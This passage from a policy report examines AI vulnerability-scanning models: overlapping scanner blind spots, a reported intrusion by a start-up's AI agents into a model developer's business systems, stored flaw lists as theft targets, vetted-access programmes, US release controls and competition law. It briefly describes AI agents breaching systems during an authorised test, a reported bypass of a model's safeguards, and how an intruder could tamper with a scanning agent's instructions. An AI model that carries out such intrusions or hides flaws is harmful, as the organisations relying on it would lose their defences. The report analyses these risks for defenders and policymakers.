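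A weaker scanner can therefore be the better second choice. If it misses 30% of flaws but its misses have a correlation of 0.2 with the first scanner's, the pair misses 9.7%. If the second scanner misses 20% but the correlation is 0.6, the pair misses 13.6%. An insurer choosing a second tool should test it on flaws that its present tool has missed, because an overall score doesn't show how much the two tools' misses overlap.

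Shared blind spots are less dangerous when criminals use the same models as defenders, because they will tend to overlook the same flaws. But a skilled attacker can have people search alongside the model, spend more on one valuable target, or wait a few months and search old code with a newer model. The flaws that defenders' models miss therefore probably help well-funded attackers more than ordinary criminals.

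### Break-ins at the model suppliers

In October 2026, a security start-up called Cathedral reported that its AI agents had got into Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) gives both companies' accounts. Cathedral was taking part in Anthropic's programme for outsiders to test its systems and report flaws. According to Cathedral's draft report, the agents exploited other companies' software that Anthropic used for administration, sales, HR and IT. They reached pay details, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

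Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a limited set of sales, HR and IT systems, but said Cathedral had not reached customers' conversations, source code or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Anthropic also said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. It accused Cathedral of overstating the national security implications and not disclosing all of its testing. Cathedral replied that it had minimized its access to data, in line with good research practice.

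The 12-hour figure covers only the successful phase of the intrusion, as Le Monde Informatique's *Des agents IA accèdent à des données internes d'Anthropic* (*AI agents access Anthropic's internal data*) points out. According to Anthropic, Cathedral had already spent days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software. Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, adds that Anthropic had no evidence that anyone else had exploited the same flaws. Cathedral, which investors have valued at $1.4 billion, benefits from publicity about breaking into a famous company, and Anthropic has an obvious interest in making the intrusion sound minor. But both companies say that Cathedral got in through a supplier's software and did not reach the models.

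Other outsiders have also gained more access than AI developers intended. In April, unauthorized users gained access to Mythos with the help of a worker at one of Anthropic's contractors, according to Tom's Hardware. Fortune (2026) described them as a group from the chat service Discord. In September, CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* reported that researchers at Hacktron, a small Indian firm, had broken into OpenAI. Their work was part of a bug-hunting programme, according to *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026). These incidents did no known harm to security customers, but they make a more serious break-in seem more plausible.

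A thief might want a developer's list of unfixed software flaws more than its pay records. Tech Brew says Mythos finds flaws so fast that the usual 90-day countdown to publication will start much more often. A developer that reports 1,000 flaws a month and keeps each one secret for three months holds about 3,000 at any time, or 30,000 if it finds ten times as many.

According to its public figures, Anthropic had reported about 4,450 flaws in open-source software by 2 November that maintainers hadn't yet patched. If only 1% of these were useful to an attacker, someone who stole the list would gain about 45 usable flaws. The 13 firms in Mosk's study together have about four zero-days a month, so 45 would be roughly 11 months' supply. Many of the listed flaws may be false or unimportant, and a thief with a strong model could find some of the real ones without stealing anything. The theft would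 mainly save the work of searching and checking, so the list will lose value as capable models become cheaper.

However, the number of stored flaws is a poor guide to their value. A US official said Mythos had found vulnerabilities in highly sensitive government systems during a test, according to KIRO 7's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. A foreign intelligence service would presumably pay more for those few than for thousands of flaws in minor programs.

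How much a thief could take also depends on how long each developer keeps its customers' data. Google keeps CodeMender customers' data for up to seven days. Anthropic began keeping customers' data for 30 days when it launched Fable 5, so that it could investigate attempts to get around the safeguards. If an insurer scans its code every week, a thief could find about one scan in Google's store and about four in Anthropic's.

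An intruder who could alter a product would be more dangerous than one who could only read stored findings. In the SolarWinds attack of 2020, Russian intelligence hid malicious code in an update to a network management program. About 18,000 customers installed it, and the attackers then broke into roughly 100 companies and nine US agencies. An intruder at an AI developer could in principle do something similar by changing a scanning agent's instructions so that it ignored one kind of flaw, and customers would have trouble telling this from an ordinary miss. The agent's permission to read its customers' code would also be valuable to a thief. The October intrusion did not reach anything of this kind.

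### One strong supplier or many weak tools

Despite these risks, small organizations may still be better off relying on one large AI developer, because the alternative is often very little protection. Anthropic noticed some of Cathedral's activity and shut it out within a day, while a small water utility with no security staff might not notice an intruder for months. Woodward and Rogoyski cite research on such "trailing-edge" organizations, which run old systems, face attackers with better tools and have trouble adopting AI defences of their own.

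Suppose attackers break into 10 of 100 small utilities each year. A shared AI supplier reduces this to 4 in a normal year, but has a 1% chance each year of failing so badly that attackers break into all 100. The expected number of break-ins is 0.99 × 4 + 0.01 × 100, or about 5 a year, half the original number. On this measure, the shared supplier is better unless the yearly chance of such a failure is above about 6%.

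Nobody has enough experience with these products to estimate that chance well. The average number of break-ins also doesn't show how bad a shared failure could be. If attackers broke into 100 utilities in one week and the country had enough incident responders to help 20 at once, 80 would have to wait, and some might have trouble supplying safe water in the meantime. The same number of break-ins spread evenly over ten years might do less harm.

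Splitting small utilities between two suppliers could reduce the danger without requiring any of them to run two tools. If half of the 100 use one developer's product and half use another's, and the two products fail independently, there is about a 2% chance each year that one product fails, but that failure exposes 50 utilities instead of 100. The average number exposed each year stays the same, while the chance of all 100 being exposed together becomes tiny. Individual utilities have little reason to arrange this, but a government or a subsidy programme could. OpenAI's $1 billion of subsidized access gives priority to water utilities, among others, so it may push many of them towards the same supplier.

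### Backups and rehearsals

A measure that protects against one kind of failure may do nothing about another, or even make it worse.

| Measure | If the service stops | If the model misses a flaw | If an intruder gets into the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second American closed model | Helps, unless the government restricts both | Helps somewhat | Puts the insurer's code at a second company |
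| An open-weight model on the insurer's own machines | Helps | Helps somewhat | Limits the loss only if it replaces the hosted model |
| A conventional scanner | Keeps basic checks going | Helps considerably | Limits the loss only if it replaces the hosted model |
| A rehearsed loss of access | Shows what stops working | No effect | Helps if staff practise cutting off the supplier |
| Deleting findings sooner | No effect | No effect | Leaves less to steal |

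Keeping a second model only on standby is cheap, but it doesn't catch flaws the first model misses. Running both models on the same code finds more flaws, but it costs roughly twice as much and gives a thief two companies to attack. The insurer could save money by running both only on its most sensitive code, such as the pages that handle medical files, and keeping the second on standby for the rest.

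Many companies already own a conventional scanner that runs locally, which is a reasonable fallback if a model becomes unavailable. A code-scanning specialist can therefore argue for renewal even when an agent finds as many flaws, although the insurer might pay only a fraction of the old price for a backup. An open-weight model can do more than a rule-based scanner, but it needs suitable hardware and someone to maintain it. Most small organizations couldn't use one unless a vendor ran it for them.

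Fallbacks don't protect against a bad update to a product that takes action on its own. After its 2024 outage, CrowdStrike began releasing detection files in stages and gave customers more control over when they receive them. The same practice would suit AI agents. The insurer could try a new model on one team's code and compare its results on old cases before letting it change code or suspend accounts across the company.

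The cheapest measure is probably to rehearse losing access to the model. On a quiet day, the insurer could block its products from reaching the model and record which features stop, how many alerts build up, whether logins fail open or closed, and how long staff take to get the backup working. It could also practise revoking the supplier's permission to read its code, which it would need to do quickly after a break-in. The European Union already requires banks and insurers to have exit plans for technology suppliers that support critical functions, but a written plan can easily overlook a model built into another vendor's product.

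Contracts are less dependable. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that smaller countries negotiate guarantees of access to frontier models, which makes sense because the producing country's government would be a party to the agreement. An insurer can ask its vendor for a similar guarantee, and for compensation if the vendor breaks it, but a contract between two companies would not have made Fable 5 available on 13 June.

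## Who decides which defenders get the strongest models

Anyone with a paid account can use Anthropic's and OpenAI's general models to review code. But those models refuse some security work, and both companies reserve their strongest models with the fewest refusals for users they have vetted. The US government sometimes helps choose these users. These decisions matter most to vendors that build products on a developer's model, because a vendor without approval can't offer the strongest models.

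### From application to approval

In April, Anthropic itself chose the first members of Project Glasswing. Since 6 October, security teams have been able to apply for one of three tiers under the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

| Tier | Typical work | Who can apply | Most users allowed | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Investigating break-ins, confirming flaws | Organizations and individuals | No default limit | 2 days |
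| Red Team Access | Staging authorized attacks, writing exploits | Organizations | 75 | 2 weeks, though reviews now take longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on systems such as power grids | Organizations | 25 | None |

Suppose the insurer hires a small firm to test whether an outsider could break into its network. The firm applies for Red Team Access in its own name, with its address, registration number and a description of its work. It also needs recognized proof of competence, such as a testing accreditation or a recent credit for finding a CVE. A firm without any must be at least a year old, employ two certified testers and supply a recent report, contract or client reference. It also has to attest that it runs background checks on its staff and controls their devices. Because the insurer is a customer, the firm needs a second approval, which takes about a week. Even then,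 the insurer receives only the finished report and can't prompt the model.

If the firm also tests the systems that transfer money between banks, it may need Specialized Access, the widest tier. Anthropic reviews each application for this tier "in collaboration with the US government", but doesn't specify whether the government can veto one. According to an October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), Glasswing members, which Anthropic chose in the spring, move into this tier without a new review for current models, while a newcomer doing the same work has to pass one.

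OpenAI is less specific about the evidence it wants for its two Daybreak tiers. It considers an applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and the applicant's ability to "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". The last factor probably favours a vendor with thousands of customers over a lone bug hunter. Individuals can apply for Daybreak Blue but not Red, and they need a hardware security key.

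Refused applicants have few options. Anthropic lets them reapply after seven days, preferably with better evidence. OpenAI says that if an individual fails its identity check, support staff can't override the result or explain the checks behind it. OpenAI has admitted that a technical error led it to remove access from some individual Daybreak Blue accounts, whose owners had to reapply with no guarantee of approval. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue*, one user reports losing access this way, failing the new check and finding nobody who could review it. A single post can't show how often this happens, but OpenAI's rules allow it. Neither company's rules provide for an appeal to an outside body.

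Helton's *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* compares Anthropic's programme to the checks banks run on their customers. But banks follow legal standards and regulators inspect how they apply them, while AI developers write and apply their own.

### Approval for rival products

Vendors have had to wait longer for Anthropic's strongest models than Anthropic's own scanner, Claude Security. In August, Anthropic let Enterprise customers run Claude Security on Mythos 5, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. In early October, Anthropic was still not accepting applications from companies that wanted to build products, including scanners, on the models in its verification programme.

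Anthropic now accepts such applications at the Defense level, but only if the vendor's customers can't prompt or otherwise direct the model, or see its raw output. Claude Security has meanwhile moved to Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

Anthropic's scanner therefore had a Mythos model for more than a month before a rival could apply through the programme to build a scanner with one. Such a delay could profit a developer, but that doesn't prove profit was the reason for it. Anthropic can monitor its own product from the first day but has to inspect other companies' products, and some vendors may have separate agreements. Price is now less of an obstacle than approval. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of Anthropic's April price for Mythos Preview.

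### The June order and the licensing argument

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. According to the law firm McDermott's summary, *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, the order gave the Treasury and two security agencies 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring models' cyber abilities. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model" and design a voluntary framework for developers. The government can have a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to other trusted partners. A rejected May draft allowed 90 days, and some in the industry had pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

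The government intervened more forcefully before the framework existed. It used export controls to stop Anthropic from supplying two models to foreigners, which led to the models' withdrawal in June. On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that it would first release GPT-5.6 only to organizations the government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI objected to making this the long-term default. The American organizations that regained access to Mythos 5 before the controls ended run or defend critical infrastructure, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic says Mythos 5 gets approval for small set of select customers*.

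The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that these events turned a supposedly voluntary programme into involuntary licensing. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reaches the same conclusion from the other side of US politics. The law scholar J. Benton Heath points out in Just Security that the order explicitly creates no mandatory licence and cites no law that would permit one. Heath expects that courts would quickly block an attempt to impose licensing without such a law.

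Both arguments can be right, because the pressure on developers doesn't depend on the order. Export controls have a separate legal basis, and a developer that refuses a voluntary request knows the Commerce Department could issue another directive. American law also exempts most export-control decisions from the usual court review of agency actions, so a customer that loses access to a model this way has little chance of overturning the decision.

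The government restricted releases twice in June, which is good evidence that it could do so in practice. The evidence is weaker that officials approve every release and choose the customers. That claim rests partly on two unnamed people in a CNBC report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), and a White House official told CNBC that the government doesn't approve private companies' releases. However, Anthropic's own rules for Specialized Access confirm that the government helps review customers for that program.

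Critics object to the lack of rules more than to government involvement. PYMNTS reports that Saif Khan, a former technology adviser in the Biden administration, called the system "opaque, almost vibes-based". Anthropic has argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

The White House finished its framework around the beginning of August but has not published it. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for the text on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes the group's complaint that the executive is choosing both companies and customers without oversight from Congress or the public. The government reached an agreement with the group in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information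 on AI Testing Framework*. On 30 October, the government withheld all 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). One was the seven-page framework, dated 31 July.

Secrecy affects some companies more than others. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the large developers have read the framework, while most open-source developers didn't get a preview. A company that knows the threshold can plan its releases around it, but a security vendor that wants to train its own model or build on an existing open-weight model has to guess where the threshold is.

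### Access for allied governments

By 22 June, OpenAI had arranged trusted access for Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and EU institutions including ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, all within about a month. It also described a separate partnership with Britain. Its announcement didn't include terms, such as how soon each government would get a new model.

Four days later, OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6. The Foundation for American Innovation understood the first recipients to be a small set of American companies. If so, an agreement with OpenAI didn't guarantee allied governments the newest model. Conner (2026) adds in *The Many Open Questions* that nobody outside the process knows whether the White House framework bars developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

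Anthropic's rules could also complicate access for US allies. In October, Anthropic said it considers whether a country's laws could compel an organization to hand over its access. It is also more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers. Cyber defence and intelligence often overlap, and Britain's NCSC, for example, is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. Anthropic is working with the US government to make more foreign organizations eligible, so the US government also has a say in their eligibility.

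Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that two countries control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier systems, which leaves most allies unable to train a comparable model. Besides negotiated guarantees, they recommend pooling resources regionally and running models on domestic computers. Running models domestically is more useful with open-weight models, because an American order could still stop a developer from supporting a closed model on a German server. Woodward and Rogoyski think the danger is mostly in the future, since basic security failings still account for most successful intrusions.

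### Anthropic's November release pause

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. The pause applies to new models, so the insurer can keep using Claude Security and Claude Fable 5.2, the current general version.

Anthropic has had trouble judging its safeguards before. On 2 June, it wrote that it did not have safeguards strong enough for a general release of Mythos-level abilities, and that it knew of no other developer that did. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that a week later the company released Fable 5 with safeguards it considered adequate. Three days after that, the government acted on Amazon's report of a way around those safeguards.

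The effect on defenders will depend on whether vetted customers get the next model during the pause. In the spring, 63 days passed between the launch of Mythos Preview and the release of Fable 5. This time the wait has no fixed end. If vetted customers get the model, a large bank could have months to search its code with it while a small water utility has to use an older one.

Anthropic could reduce that gap by running the new model inside Claude Security, where customers see findings without directing the model. That would help defenders while limiting misuse, but it would also give customers a reason to choose Anthropic's scanner over a vendor's. A restriction intended for safety could therefore contribute to absorption by replacement.

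A long pause also protects less if other developers don't wait. If the pause outlasts the four-to-seven-month lag that AISI measured in open-weight models, attackers could download a model about as strong as the one Anthropic was withholding. Defenders could download it too, but a utility without security staff would probably find it harder to use than a finished product.

### The head start and the people left out

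Anthropic restricts access to Mythos, arguing that the same ability helps both attackers and defenders, so the people who maintain widely used software should have it first. Their work also protects organizations without access. When Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, for example, an insurer that runs Windows benefits. The firms in Glasswing disclosed many more flaws after they got the model.

The head start was short, however. Vendors usually get 90 days to fix a reported flaw, so a flaw reported on 7 April could still have been unfixed when Fable 5 came out on 9 June. The overlap was less dangerous than it appears from those dates, because some partners had started in March and Fable 5's safeguards made it less useful to attackers than Mythos.

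OpenAI argues for wider access, saying that frontier defensive abilities "should not be concentrated in the hands of a few", but it also restricts its strongest cyber models. OpenAI and Anthropic have differed mainly in how many defenders they admit. Anthropic's Glasswing had roughly 200 members after its June expansion, while OpenAI had approved 2,000 organizations and workspaces by September. Anthropic's open applications have since brought the two approaches closer.

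Mosk raises a harder objection, that restricted access creates a security gap between firms in different countries. Anthropic's terms exclude firms controlled from China, but this can also harm those firms' customers. An American family with a Chinese-made router is less safe if the router's manufacturer has weaker tools for finding flaws. The best reply is that China's disclosure rules would require the manufacturer to report any flaws it found to a government ministry.

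Independent researchers could close part of this gap. They can now apply for Defense Access and use it for their own bug bounty work. A researcher in Canada could search the router's software and report flaws to the manufacturer, although the manufacturer would still have to tell the ministry. Individuals can't get Red Team Access, which covers exploit development, and this is a disadvantage now that Google's bounties favour difficult exploits.

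Both companies now give fairly wide access to models that find and fix flaws, and restrict the models that help most with attacks. This is a sensible way to reduce misuse, but it does less for small vendors and allied governments, which mainly worry about whether they will get the next model on time.

### Powers over concentration

Competition authorities and financial regulators could limit some of the developers' power, but most of their rules weren't written with AI models in mind.

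| Power | Status | What it can address | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merger control | In force | A developer's purchase of a security vendor | Scanners that developers build themselves |
| Law on tying and bundling | In force | A dominant firm's bundle that shuts out rivals | Bundles from firms without a dominant position |
| Law on refusal to supply | In force, but narrow | A dominant firm that cuts off a rival | Most refusals by other firms |
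| British rules for Microsoft's business software | Proposed designation, with a decision due by February 2027 | Terms for products such as Defender and Entra | Anthropic and OpenAI |
| EU rules on banks' and insurers' technology (DORA) | In force since January 2025 | Financial firms' dependence on suppliers | Customers outside finance |
| British rules for critical suppliers to finance | In force since January 2025; each supplier needs a Treasury designation | Failures that could threaten financial stability | Suppliers without a designation |

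Merger control is the most straightforward form of oversight. American and European authorities reviewed and cleared Google's purchase of Wiz, and regulators still have to approve CrowdStrike's purchase of Zscaler. But Anthropic and OpenAI entered code scanning by building their own products, so there was no merger to review.

Bundling cases usually depend on whether the firm is dominant. European authorities generally presume dominance when a firm has more than half of a market, and American courts often look for a larger share. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is clearly dominant, since so many customers pay both. Regulators have had a stronger case against Microsoft. In September 2025 the European Commission accepted a binding commitment from Microsoft to sell its office suites at a lower price without Teams, its chat program. The Commission's earlier remedy, which required Microsoft to offer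 Windows without its media player, had not required a discount.

A vendor that lost access to a model would have trouble forcing the developer to restore it. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the US Supreme Court held that even a monopolist is generally free to choose its trading partners, though in narrow circumstances it may be liable for ending a profitable arrangement with a rival. European law is somewhat more favourable to the vendor. In a 2025 case about Google's Android Auto, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a dominant firm that built a platform for other companies to use may have to give a rival access, even if the rival could survive without it. Models sold to outside programmers resemble such a platform. But the court also accepted security as a possible reason for refusal, and an AI developer would cite it.

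The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) applies whether or not a supplier dominates its market. When a European insurer buys technology for a critical function, its contract must set a notice period for termination and a transition period during which the supplier keeps providing the service. Monitoring security alerts is more likely to count as a critical function than running a weekly code scan. European authorities can also designate a supplier as critical to the whole financial sector, inspect it and recommend changes. If the supplier ignores the recommendations, national regulators can ultimately order financial firms to stop using its services.

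The first DORA list of critical suppliers, published in November 2025, named 19 companies. It included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but not Anthropic or OpenAI. Designation would bring a developer under direct supervision, but supervisors couldn't make the developer break an American export order. Designation would therefore help more with commercial and technical interruptions than with political ones.

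### Matching remedies to harms

Published criteria would reduce favouritism and guesswork. Anthropic already publishes much of what it asks applicants for. Anthropic and OpenAI could also publish how many applicants they refuse, why, and whether rival vendors fare worse than others. They could give refused applicants a written reason and an outside review. They would still need to keep their methods for detecting forged documents secret, which is a fair reason for OpenAI not to explain its identity checks in detail. The White House could similarly keep its benchmark classified while publishing who may take part, on what terms and under which law.

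To address the delay that Anthropic's product rules allow, a developer could promise rival vendors the same model on the same day as its own scanner gets it, provided their products meet the same controls. But the developer might then hold back its scanner while it checked rival products, leaving defenders to wait. Allowing rivals' access to lag by at most 30 days would be a reasonable compromise. Competition authorities probably couldn't impose these terms without a finding of dominance, but a large government customer could ask for them in a contract.

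Disclosure deadlines would stop developers and vendors from keeping flaws secret indefinitely. Such deadlines suit companies such as Microsoft, which can pay people to write patches. For open-source projects, a rigid 90-day rule could make flaws public long before anyone had fixed them, because maintainers already have a long backlog of reports. OpenAI cites research that found that fewer than ten developers wrote more than 90% of the code in 94% of the widely used projects studied.

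Deadlines for such projects therefore need to come with help. OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme pays security experts to check reports and patches before they reach maintainers. Projects accepted dozens of patches from its first five-day sprint. Anthropic has committed $35 million in credits for open-source security, but credits mainly pay for model use, and many maintainers are short of time.

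Outside testing could correct a developer's mistakes about its own safeguards. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that testers from the two government institutes found a range of weaknesses in the company's filters, before and after release. Testing could also expose an unnecessary restriction, for instance by showing that older public models can already do the same work. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also imposed the June export controls, so a second opinion from a foreign institute such as AISI would be valuable. Testing wouldn't do much to limit a developer's power over rival vendors.

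If developers gave notice before withdrawing access to a model, customers would have time to switch. OpenAI is giving at least two months' notice before it removes an older cyber model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, from its programming interface on 1 February 2027. A developer can't give such notice if someone is misusing its model or a government orders an immediate shutdown, but some interruptions have ordinary causes. Under Anthropic's rules for customers who connect through its programming interface, an organization that exceeds its tier's user limit loses the special access in every workspace until it is back within the limit. If an administrator added a 76th person to a Red Team account, the other 75 would lose access too. A warning and a few days to correct the mistake would prevent this at little risk. OpenAI could also have let users keep their access while it rechecked the accounts affected by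 its own error, except where it had evidence of misuse.
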